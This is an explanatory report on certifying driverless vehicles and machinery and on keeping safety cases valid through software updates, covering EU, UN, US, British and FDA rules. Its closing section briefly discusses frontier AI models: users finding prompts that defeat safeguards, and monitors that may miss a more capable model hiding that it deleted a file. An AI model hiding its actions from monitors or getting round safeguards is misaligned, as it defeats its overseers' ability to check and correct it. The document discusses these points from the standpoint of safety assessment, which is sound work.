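A manufacturer that follows GTR 26 gains a legal right to sell only where national law provides one, as the regulation does not lead to an approval that other countries must recognise. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country that has signed the underlying agreement is expected to begin putting all or part of such a regulation into its own law. A country that decides it cannot do so gives its reasons in writing. China told negotiators that it was preparing a national regulation based on the draft, with more detailed provisions.

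### Machinery in the European Union

The yard tractor works inside depots and comes under the EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. Most machinery manufacturers can check their own product, declare that it meets the law and put the CE mark on it. For a short list of machines and safety components, a notified body must take part in the assessment.

The list includes safety components and built-in machine systems that ensure a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" using machine learning. For a built-in system, the requirement covers only that system. A notified body would have to examine how the tractor detects people, for example, but not the coupling that holds the trailer.

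| Function of the yard tractor | Does it need a notified body? |
|---|---|
| A fixed program stops the tractor when a laser scanner detects an obstacle | No, because it uses no machine learning |
| A neural network decides which trailer to move next | No, if safety does not depend on the decision |
| A network detects people and keeps learning from what it sees at the depot | Yes |
| A network detects people, but its training ended before the sale | Unclear |

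It is unclear whether a network frozen before sale has self-evolving behaviour, and this case matters most because many manufacturers freeze their networks. On a literal reading it does not, since the network processes every image with the same parameters until an engineer replaces them. The regulation's safety requirements support this reading, because they require manufacturers to consider hazards from the foreseeable evolution of a system with self-evolving behaviour after it goes on the market.

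A broader reading would include any safety function whose behaviour came from machine learning, even if the learning has stopped. The reason for outside assessment applies to these frozen networks too. The tractor that failed to detect a crouching driver did so because of its training data, and would have done so whether or not it continued to learn.

The literal reading seems to fit the wording better, but it produces an odd result. A manufacturer could avoid the notified body by freezing a badly trained network, while a competitor with a better network that learns cautiously in use would need one. The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", so a manufacturer with a frozen network should get an answer from the authorities before relying on its own declaration.

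### Oxa's terminal tractor

A real machine much like the invented tractor has already been assessed. In December 2026, Browning (2026) reported in *Oxa autonomous tractor secures EU certification for AI safety* that TÜV SÜD had certified a driverless terminal tractor, which tows goods around ports and logistics yards using software from Oxa, an Oxford company. TÜV SÜD assessed the tractor's perception and collision avoidance under the new Machinery Regulation, along with its protection against cyberattacks, and called it the first machinery it had certified in which AI performs safety functions.

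Unlike TÜV SÜD's work for Waymo and Mobileye, this assessment covered a product, so it is more relevant to whether the machine detects people. A depot manager would still need to know what the examiners tested, in what weather and with which software.

Paul Newman, Oxa's founder and chief executive, told Browning that from January manufacturers will not be able to self-declare a machine whose safety functions depend on machine learning. This is the broad reading of the law. Newman may be right, but Oxa would benefit if the authorities agreed with him, because competitors with frozen networks would then need the kind of certificate that Oxa already has.

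The first certified tractors are going to Dubai, where Oxa's joint venture will use them in a working port. EU law does not apply there, so the certificate counts only to the extent that the port, its insurers and the local authorities choose to recognise it. In the EU, the same certificate could be required for sale. Oxa also offers its technology as a kit for existing industrial vehicles and plans to add vehicle types during 2027. A certificate for the tractor would not automatically cover those vehicles, which may have different brakes and blind spots.

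### The United States

US federal law does not require manufacturers to get approval before selling a car. The manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects and seek a recall after the sale. Those standards do not require a safety case for an automated driving system or an outside audit of one. Some states, including California, require their own permits for driverless operation.

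On 15 January 2025, NHTSA proposed a voluntary national programme, the ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program (AV STEP). Manufacturers, developers and fleet operators applying to join would have had to submit an independent assessment of their safety case and safety management system. Federal regulators would therefore have received an outside opinion before a crash prompted them to investigate.

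Companies objected that it was unclear who would qualify as an independent assessor. The concern was fair, because a narrow rule could exclude most of the people able to do the work, while a loose one would let a developer hire a friendly consultant. NHTSA could have addressed this by publishing criteria for assessors and starting with a few applicants, but it would then have needed staff able to judge the assessors.

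NHTSA withdrew the proposal in June 2026, citing a re-evaluation, the comments it had received and progress on its other work on automated driving. It did not single out the dispute about assessors, so its explanation does not show how much that objection mattered.

NHTSA has since turned to voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026 it opened a consultation on possible topics, including safety management systems and safety cases, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The consultation is due to stay open for a year, and NHTSA plans to issue draft guidance chapter by chapter. Developers will be free to ignore the guidance unless Congress, a state or a contract makes it binding.

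In January 2026, NHTSA asked the public whether the draft GTR 26 conflicted with American safety standards or would affect innovation. If the agency adopted the regulation's safety-case requirement, manufacturers could probably certify their own compliance, as they do with other federal standards. The United States could therefore require safety cases without requiring an outside assessment before sale.

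### Great Britain

In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a vehicle that can drive itself safely and legally. A private certificate could support an application, but only the government can grant the authorisation. A named company must take responsibility for how the vehicle drives, and the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives while it is driving itself. Authorisation therefore changes who answers for a mistake as well as where the vehicle may go. The government must judge safety by a statement of principles, which was still a draft in 2026. The Act requires these principles to aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. It also makes it a crime for the responsible company to give false safety information, or to withhold safety information in certain circumstances.

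### After a refusal or withdrawal

The practical value of a certificate is easiest to see when a developer cannot get one or loses it.

| Arrangement | Refusal before sale | Withdrawal later |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary certificate | The developer can still sell, unless a contract or another rule prevents it | Customers and insurers may react, but the product can stay in use |
| EU machinery that needs a notified body | The manufacturer cannot lawfully use the CE mark or sell the machine in the EU | The manufacturer must stop selling it, and national authorities can order a recall |
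| EU automated vehicles | The manufacturer cannot sell the vehicle as an approved type | Loss of the safety management certificate can lead to loss of the vehicle's approval |
| UN Regulation 185, once in force | The manufacturer has no approval for other countries to recognise | The approval can no longer support new sales in those countries |
| US federal law | NHTSA has no general approval to refuse | NHTSA can seek a recall, and states can suspend their own permits |
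| Great Britain | The vehicle cannot operate as an authorised self-driving vehicle | The government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation |

In the EU, losing the certificate for a safety management system does not automatically cancel the approval of the vehicles. The Commission treats expiry or withdrawal of the certificate as a modification of the approval, and the authority may withdraw the approval if the manufacturer no longer meets the conditions for it. A manufacturer whose certificate expired because of a late audit could therefore have a better chance of keeping its approval than one that had stopped investigating incidents.

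Withdrawing a type approval mainly prevents further sales. Vehicles already on the road could still have the fault that led to the withdrawal, and a national authority may need to use its other powers to restrict or recall them. California's suspension of Cruise's permits had a more immediate effect because it applied to operation. For machines such as the yard tractor, the depot's duty to protect its workers continues whatever happens to the certificate.

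If an authority refuses an application, the manufacturer loses time and sales. If it withdraws an approval after a city has come to depend on a driverless bus service, passengers also lose their transport. The authority then has a strong reason to accept a plan for corrective action instead, even when the evidence would not have justified initial approval.

A refusal has less effect if the manufacturer can apply to another body, as it can for a voluntary certificate. EU vehicle law makes this harder, because a manufacturer may apply for approval of a type in only one member state, and authorities must inform one another when they refuse or withdraw an approval. An applicant for a notified body's type examination must likewise declare that it has not lodged the same application with another body. A manufacturer can still apply first to the authority or notified body it expects to be the most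 lenient.

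## Updates: when a certificate stops describing the system

A certificate can go out of date while it is still legally valid. Suppose assessors conclude in March that release 4.2 of a yard tractor's software detects people at 15 metres in rain at a particular depot. By June the manufacturer may have installed release 4.3, a second haulage company may have moved into the depot, and grit may have scratched the camera lenses. The assessors' conclusion still holds for release 4.2 under the March conditions, but the depot manager needs to know whether the tractor is safe now.

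### Four kinds of change

A code update changes instructions that people wrote. Suppose engineers correct the program that decides which trailer the tractor moves next. The claims about detection and braking still hold if the engineers can show that this program affects neither. This is easy to show if the safety functions run on a separate computer, but if everything shares one processor, a slower version of the program could delay braking.

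Retraining a model affects more of the safety case. Release 4.3 contains a detector that the manufacturer retrained to recognise crouching people, so every claim about detecting people needs new evidence. The stopping distance may also change. The 7.5-metre figure includes the distance the tractor travels in the half second before the brakes act. If the new network takes 0.2 seconds longer to process an image, the tractor travels another metre and stops in 8.5. In the near miss with the crouching lorry driver, the tractor detected the driver at 8.5 metres and stopped one metre short, but with the slower network, detection at the same distance would have left no gap.

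The manufacturer can also widen the operational design domain without changing the software. Suppose it raises the speed limit from 18 to about 25 km/h, or 7 metres a second. The tractor then needs 13.3 metres to stop, travelling 3.5 metres before the brakes act and 9.8 metres while braking. The old claims still hold at 18 km/h, but at the higher speed the margin between the detection distance and the stopping distance shrinks from 7.5 metres to 1.7.

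Finally, operating conditions can change even when the system does not. If the depot gives its staff long dark rain capes, the dummy used in the rain trials no longer resembles the people in the yard, though the trial records are still accurate.

| Change | Claims that usually survive | Claims that need new support | What should start a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code update | Those the changed code cannot affect | Those that share its data, timing or hardware | The release |
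| Retrained model | Brakes, steering and other hardware | Everything the model detects or decides, and its processing time | The release |
| Wider ODD | All claims, within the old limits | All claims, in the added conditions | The decision to widen it |
| Changed world | Claims that do not depend on what changed | Claims whose assumptions have become false | Somebody noticing |

The changed world is the easiest of these to miss, because no engineer does anything that would start a review.

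### How much of the old evidence counts

Suppose a driverless car's software has driven 100 million miles without a serious failure. The formula for failure-free driving gives 95 per cent confidence that its rate of serious failures is below about 3 per 100 million miles. The developer then releases a successor, which drives 5 million miles without a serious failure. The successor's own record supports only a rate below about 60 per 100 million miles. The successor may well be safer, but it has not driven enough miles to show this from its driving record alone.

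The old miles count in full only if the developer can show that the successor is no more dangerous. A weaker argument earns partial credit. Suppose the developer can show that the successor fails at most k times as often as the old version. If the successor's rate is r failures per million miles, the old version's rate was at least r/k, and the chance of both clean records is at most:

e^(−r × (100/k + 5))

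Each old mile therefore counts as 1/k of a new one.

| What the developer can show about the successor | Miles that count | Rate supported at 95% confidence, per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| It fails no more often than the old version (k = 1) | 105 million | 2.9 |
| It fails at most twice as often (k = 2) | 55 million | 5.4 |
| It fails at most ten times as often (k = 10) | 15 million | 20 |
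| Nothing | 5 million | 60 |

The value of k has to come from engineering, and the 95 per cent figure does not account for uncertainty in k. An auditor who sees a claim based on "105 million miles" should ask what justifies setting k to 1.

Waiting for each version to build its own record is seldom practical. Waymo's fleet was driving two million miles a week in the autumn of 2025, and at that rate a version needs 50 weeks to cover 100 million miles. A company that releases software every month will have replaced that version long before then.

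### Why a small change to a network can have large effects

Any software can behave in ways its developers didn't expect, as the release behind Waymo's school-bus recall did. In a conventional program, an engineer can at least list the parts that use a changed line, but retraining a neural network can alter how it processes every image. Adding 2,000 pictures of crouching people to the tractor's 200,000 training images increases the data by 1 per cent, but an engineer can infer very little from that figure about how much the network's behaviour will change.

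A detector also turns gradual scores into yes-or-no decisions. Suppose the tractor reports a person when the network's score reaches 0.50, and release 4.2 gave a woman with an umbrella 0.52 at 15 metres. If release 4.3 gives her 0.49, the score has fallen by only 0.03, but the tractor no longer detects her at that distance and may not until she is 12 metres away.

Average accuracy can conceal such changes. Suppose release 4.2 misses 100 people in 10,000 test images and release 4.3 misses 90. If release 4.3 corrects 70 of the old mistakes and makes 60 new ones, it misses 60 people whom the tractor used to detect, and all 60 might be carrying umbrellas. An auditor should therefore ask for the images on which the two releases disagree, as well as both totals.

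### What would justify carrying evidence over

Engineers usually start with an impact analysis. They trace each changed part up through the safety case and mark every claim that the change could affect. Of the 400 links between claims and evidence in the tractor's case, they might find that 110 depend on the detector and carry over the other 290. This requires a complete record of dependencies. If nobody recorded that the stopping distance depends on the network's processing time, the engineers would carry over the 7.5-metre figure without measuring it again. An auditor can choose some of the 290 links and ask what would have to be true for the update to affect them.

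After changing a system, engineers run regression tests, which repeat the tests the old version passed. These tests lose value if the engineers keep retraining until a version passes. Suppose an inadequate network has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the engineers try 20 such networks with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The manufacturer should reserve a final set of tests that the engineers do not use during retraining, and record every attempt.

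Replaying logged driving gives the tests more variety. Engineers feed recordings from the depots to both the old and new releases and look for moments when their decisions differ. If 1,000 hours of recordings produce 400 differences, a small team can examine them all. The comparison cannot reveal a person whom both releases miss. The replay also becomes less realistic after the first difference, because the recording shows what happened with the old release driving. If release 4.3 would have braked two seconds earlier, the later images come from places it would not yet have reached.

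A staged release tests the new version in service while limiting the harm it can do. Suppose the manufacturer has 500 tractors, each working 20 hours a day, and installs release 4.3 on ten of them for 30 days. Together, those ten work 6,000 hours. If the release has a fault that appears on average once in 2,000 hours, the manufacturer has a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Across the whole fleet, the same fault would have appeared about five times a day. But if a fault appears on average once in 200,000 hours, the trial has only a 3 per cent chance of revealing it, and after full release it would appear somewhere in the fleet about every 20 days.

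The trial also has to take place in relevant conditions. Testing ten tractors at a dry depot would reveal little about how the update performs in rain. A manufacturer that wants to carry over evidence about rare failures needs all of these methods, plus a reason to believe that the faults these methods would miss are no more common than before the update.

### UN Regulation 156

Regulators cannot examine every release, so they have looked for ways to approve the updating process, or certain changes, in advance. For road vehicles, UN Regulation 156 provides for approval of the updating process. It would not apply to a yard tractor that never leaves its depot, but it would cover a version of the campus shuttle approved for public roads. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page by Britain's vehicle approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, gives the dates for the EU. The regulation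 has applied there since July 2024 to all new approvals of whole vehicle types in unlimited series. It applied from July 2022 where the manufacturer's updates affected approved characteristics after registration.

Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, a copy of the original text, sets out how the system works:

1. The manufacturer sets up a software update management system, meaning the processes by which it prepares, checks and delivers updates.
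2. An approval authority or its technical service assesses those processes. If they meet the requirements, the authority issues a certificate valid for at most three years.
3. The authority or technical service tests a vehicle of the type to verify that the manufacturer has put its documented measures into practice.
4. Before each update, the manufacturer works out which systems the update may affect, whether it changes anything that the authority approved, and whether the old test results still cover the vehicle.
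5. The manufacturer records its reasons, the vehicles it will update, whether it sought approval, and confirmation that the update passed its checks.

The question about test results is the most useful one for a safety case because it amounts to whether existing evidence still applies after an update, but the manufacturer answers it. When a change affects what the authority approved under Regulation 156, the manufacturer must notify the authority, which can either accept that the vehicle still complies or require another test report.

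The Vehicle Certification Agency describes this regulation as audit-based, with interviews as well as a review of the management system. The certificate reflects this, since in the model printed in the Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), the authority fills in the manufacturer's name, the report number and the expiry date, but no software version. An update therefore cannot make the certificate inaccurate, because the certificate does not describe the software. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) explains that UN negotiators have since amended the model to identify the version of the regulation that the manufacturer met, because a newer version may require a different management system.

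The manufacturer identifies the software with a separate number, the RX Software Identification Number (RXSWIN), where X stands for the number of another UN regulation. A car might have one RXSWIN for the software relevant to its steering approval and another for its automated lane keeping. An inspector can read the numbers through the car's diagnostic socket, or read the software versions instead if the car does not store the numbers.

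The manufacturer has to change an RXSWIN only when a software change leads to a new or extended approval. If it decides that a retrained detector does not affect the approval, the car keeps the same number, and the inspector cannot tell from it that the detector has changed. The manufacturer must also keep a register of the software versions behind each number, with checksums or similar data that show whether anyone has altered the files. An auditor therefore needs the register as well as the number. Japan has asked whether authorities other than the one that granted the approval can expect to see the register, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Questions concerning RxSWIN procedures*.

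Regulation 156 also covers the installation of over-the-air updates. The vehicle must have enough power to finish the update, and if the update fails or stops halfway, the vehicle must be able to return to its previous software or enter a safe state. These requirements protect against failed installations, but the manufacturer also needs its own plan for quickly reversing an update that installs correctly and then makes the vehicle drive badly.

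The authority may check the management system at any time and withdraw the certificate if the manufacturer no longer meets the requirements. But if the certificate merely expires, approvals of existing vehicle types remain valid. The EU's rules on automated driving are stricter on this point.

Responsibility can also be split between countries. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in March 2026 Germany described a case in which one authority had issued the certificate and another the type approval, which caused problems with assessment and enforcement. Germany proposed that a single authority do both. Britain replied that a management system covers a manufacturer's entire organisation, so the rule would have huge consequences for companies that use several authorities. It suggested that the authorities exchange information instead. Germany's concern seems more serious for a safety case, because an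 authority that knows the vehicle can better judge whether the manufacturer was right to call an update harmless. Sharing the update records would address much of that concern without forcing companies to move all their approvals.

Another proposal, from May 2026, would amend 13 UN regulations, including those on braking, steering and lane keeping, to add provisions on software identification and updates. A manufacturer could then seek separate approvals for the software on new vehicles and on those already registered. This would help with fleets in which cars of the same type run different releases.

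*First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Bennett Jones of the UN rules for driverless vehicles adopted in June 2026, lists a prohibition on self-modifying systems. That should prevent a car from retraining itself on the road, so changes arrive as releases a person has decided to install. The rules on those releases are still developing, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG* lists system updates among the topics that the UN working group on automated driving has set aside for future work.

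### WeRide's certificate

On 30 November 2026 WeRide, a Chinese driverless-vehicle company, announced that it had received a certificate for ISO 24089, the international standard on software update engineering for road vehicles, after an assessment by the German testing company DEKRA. 快科技's *全球首个！文远知行获ISO 24089认证* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, describes WeRide as the first autonomous-driving company to obtain one.

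ISO 24089 is the closest standard to Regulation 156, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency, and the UN's non-mandatory guidance on the regulation refers to it. A vehicle manufacturer that uses WeRide's software could therefore find WeRide's certificate helpful when preparing for an audit under the regulation. WeRide's certificate cannot replace the one the regulation requires, which only an approval authority can issue.

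DEKRA's assessment of WeRide's engineering processes gives some reason to think that WeRide knows which vehicles will receive an update and checks its compatibility with them. 快科技 reports that WeRide has built update safety into the whole process, so that every update is safe, stable and controlled, but a process assessment cannot establish that, especially for updates WeRide has not written yet. Evidence on whether release 12, for example, recognises cyclists as well as release 11 did belongs in the safety case.

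The process matters more for WeRide than for a company with one route, because its business covers 13 countries and more than 60 cities. A release that improves driving in the city where engineers tested it could perform worse elsewhere, among unfamiliar road signs or vehicles. An auditor could learn a lot by asking how WeRide decided that one recent release was suitable for each city, and whether it kept any city on the old version.

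WeRide also obtained a certificate in 2023 for ISO/SAE 21434, the standard on vehicle cybersecurity. The two standards complement each other, since an attacker who can send false updates could change every vehicle in a fleet. However, encryption does not detect mistakes in legitimate updates.

### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers ask for approval of future changes along with the device, by submitting a predetermined change control plan. Congress explicitly authorized the FDA to approve these plans in 2022, and the agency issued its final guidance on plans for AI-enabled software in December 2024.

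A plan has three parts. The manufacturer first describes the specific changes it intends to make. It then sets out a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining method, the tests and their acceptance criteria, and how users will receive the update. Last, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how one change might affect another. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the protocol.

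The manufacturer of software that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new scanner models. It might promise to release a retrained version only if that version finds at least 95 per cent of collapsed lungs in a fresh set of 1,000 positive cases. If a version finds only 940, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. Adding pneumonia detection would fall outside the plan and generally require a new submission.

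This gives the regulator more control than an audit of the update process would, because the FDA sees the acceptance criteria before anybody knows the results. A company under commercial pressure cannot then relax the criteria to pass an update that narrowly fails. However, the regulator has to understand the proposed changes well enough to judge the criteria, and a plan can cover only changes the manufacturer foresees. It will often omit the change most urgently needed after an unexpected accident.

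The EU AI Act similarly requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk AI system undergoes a substantial modification. It defines this as a change made after the system goes on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Anyone else who makes such a change, for example a hospital that retrains a purchased model, can become subject to the provider's legal duties.

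Under the Act, changes to a system that keeps learning after sale are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. A provider that retrains a frozen model every quarter could rely on the general definition of substantial modification instead, but only if it planned those changes in the original assessment. An assessor cannot evaluate a statement such as "we will improve the model from time to time", so providers would do well to specify the data, tests and limits, as an FDA plan does.

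The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to specific uses it lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. In general, a system already on the market when the requirements take effect must meet them only if its design later changes significantly. This could give providers a reason to postpone useful redesigns.

The yard tractor comes under the EU's Machinery Regulation, so neither set of dates helps with it. That regulation has its own definition of substantial modification, which broadly covers changes after sale, including digital ones, that the manufacturer did not plan and that create a hazard or increase a risk enough to require further protective measures. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties. If a depot's own technicians retrained the detector, the depot could become legally responsible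 for the tractor's conformity.

| Approach | What the authority examines beforehand | Who judges an individual update | What sends the change back for outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 156 | The process for managing updates | The manufacturer | A change that affects an approval |
| FDA change control plan | The planned changes, methods and acceptance criteria | The manufacturer, using those criteria | A change outside the plan, or a departure from its protocol |
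| EU AI Act, where an outside assessor is required | The system and the changes planned for it | The provider | A substantial modification |

### Indicators that start a review

All these arrangements begin with a decision to change the product. Safety performance indicators can also show that the world has changed, or that an update has had an unexpected effect. For an indicator to start a review, the manufacturer has to decide in advance what value is too high and what will happen when the indicator reaches it.

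Suppose the tractor's safety case depends on the system detecting people late no more than once in 1,000 encounters. The fleet has 5,000 encounters a month, so at that rate it would average five late detections a month. The manufacturer could set the alarm threshold at ten. If the true rate is still one in 1,000, chance alone will set off the alarm in about 3 per cent of months, or about once in three years. If the rate doubles, the alarm has a 54 per cent chance of going off in any one month. Lowering the threshold to eight raises that chance to 78 per cent, but false alarms then occur in 13 per cent of months, and staff may start to ignore them.

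The count should start again with each release. If the manufacturer reports a 12-month average, and release 4.3 doubles the rate of late detections in the last month, the average rises by only about 8 per cent. The manufacturer also needs a way to count people the detector misses altogether, such as having staff review a random sample of video.

Some indicators can track the safety case's assumptions instead of the tractor itself. The manufacturer could record how many people enter the yard each hour, how often rainfall exceeds 10 millimetres an hour, and what staff wear. It probably would not have thought of rain capes, but checking 100 random images of people in the yard each month might still reveal them.

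*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) applies these ideas to AI models. It proposes a management system that links the claims in a safety case to information about the model and to safety performance indicators. When a test result or indicator changes, software can check the linked claims and alert the people responsible to any that may no longer hold. Someone still has to decide what the change means and whether to restrict the model.

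They demonstrate the system on a template for a safety case about a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. If a new test contradicted an assumption in the case about what the model could not do, the system would flag the claims that depend on that assumption. This is considerably better than leaving a PDF unchanged until its next scheduled review. But a demonstration on a template cannot show how well the method works in a company under pressure to release, and the software can only follow links that somebody entered. If nobody linked the tractor's stopping distance to the network's processing time, a change in processing time would not cause the dynamic case to flag the stopping distance.

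### Whether the developer can judge its own updates

Under each of these regulatory approaches, the developer judges most updates itself, even though deciding that an update needs outside approval could delay its release by months. *Software updates*, a page by the Dutch approval authority RDW, explains that RDW checks continuing compliance with information and cooperation from the manufacturer. An authority that relies on the manufacturer's account could audit a well-organised process for years without discovering that the manufacturer's engineers regularly underestimate the effects of retraining.

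Having outside assessors review every update would be impractical. The review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months. If every weekly release needed a similar review, one product would require 208 person-months of work a year, or more than 17 full-time reviewers. Reviewing every update would also delay safety fixes. For example, a tractor that fails to detect crouching people should not keep its old detector for months while an assessor reviews the new one.

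More practically, auditors can check the developer's judgements afterwards. Under Regulation 156, the manufacturer must record whether it sought approval for each update, so an auditor can list the updates the manufacturer decided not to submit. The auditor could then repeat the impact analysis and a few of the tests for a random sample of them, much as engineering colleges rechecked pollution readings in Gujarat.

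A sample can miss mistakes. Suppose a manufacturer called 50 updates harmless in a year and was wrong about five. An auditor who rechecked five at random would miss all the wrong ones 58 per cent of the time. Rechecking ten would reduce this to 31 per cent. The chance of being caught and losing its certificate might still deter a company from mislabelling updates, but rechecking would not protect people who were near the tractor before the recheck took place.

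An outside assessor should therefore review some changes before release, whatever the developer thinks of them. Obvious candidates are a retrained person detector and a higher speed limit. The rule could name these changes in advance, so the developer would have less room to classify a major change as minor. Urgent fixes could go out at once with temporary restrictions, such as a lower speed, while the assessor examined them. Auditors would still have to trust the developer about the remaining updates, but those would be less dangerous.

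### AI models replaced every few months

Developers of frontier AI often replace the whole model instead of correcting part of it, and the new model may do things that its predecessor could not. Millions of harmless conversations with the old model are poor evidence about the safety of a new one that can find and exploit software flaws by itself. The tractor's manufacturer has some grounds for comparing a new software release with the old one, because both move trailers around a yard.

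Safety cases based on a lack of ability are especially short-lived, because each improvement in the product weakens them. Suppose a developer argues that its models cannot carry out a serious cyberattack as long as they score below 60 on a certain test. Its current model scores 42, and its models have been gaining three points a month. The argument should last six months, or three if the models start improving twice as fast. METR found that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before, which affects when a safety case expires as well as what it concludes. A developer that set its review dates by the old pace would review its models too late.

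An AI model can also become more dangerous without any change to its parameters. A developer may connect it to a web browser, give it a longer memory or let many copies work together. Users may discover a way of prompting it that defeats its safeguards. The developer's changes resemble widening a vehicle's ODD, and the users' discovery resembles a change in the world around the vehicle, but both can happen within days of an AI model's release.

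Outside reviewers have trouble keeping up with changes to AI systems. The review of DeepMind's safety case, for example, appeared long after the period the case was meant to cover. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) agree to update the safety reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and sooner if the justification no longer holds. Six months is a reasonable upper limit for a model that has not changed much, but a developer could train and release a successor in that time.

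Evidence about how a developer secures its computers, monitors its agents and responds to incidents can carry over from one model to the next, provided those arrangements are still in place. But the developer must repeat the tests of the model itself and show that the monitoring still works on a more capable model. A monitor that caught 95 of the old model's 100 attempts to hide that it had deleted a file might catch far fewer attempts by a model that is better at hiding them.

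Reviewers can therefore prepare the lasting part of the assessment before a new model exists and agree on the tests, thresholds and conditions of release. When the model is ready, they would have to run and interpret the tests, which could take weeks instead of months. The developer would still have to restrict the model until the reviewers finished. This includes restricting use inside the company, where staff may start using the model long before the public can.
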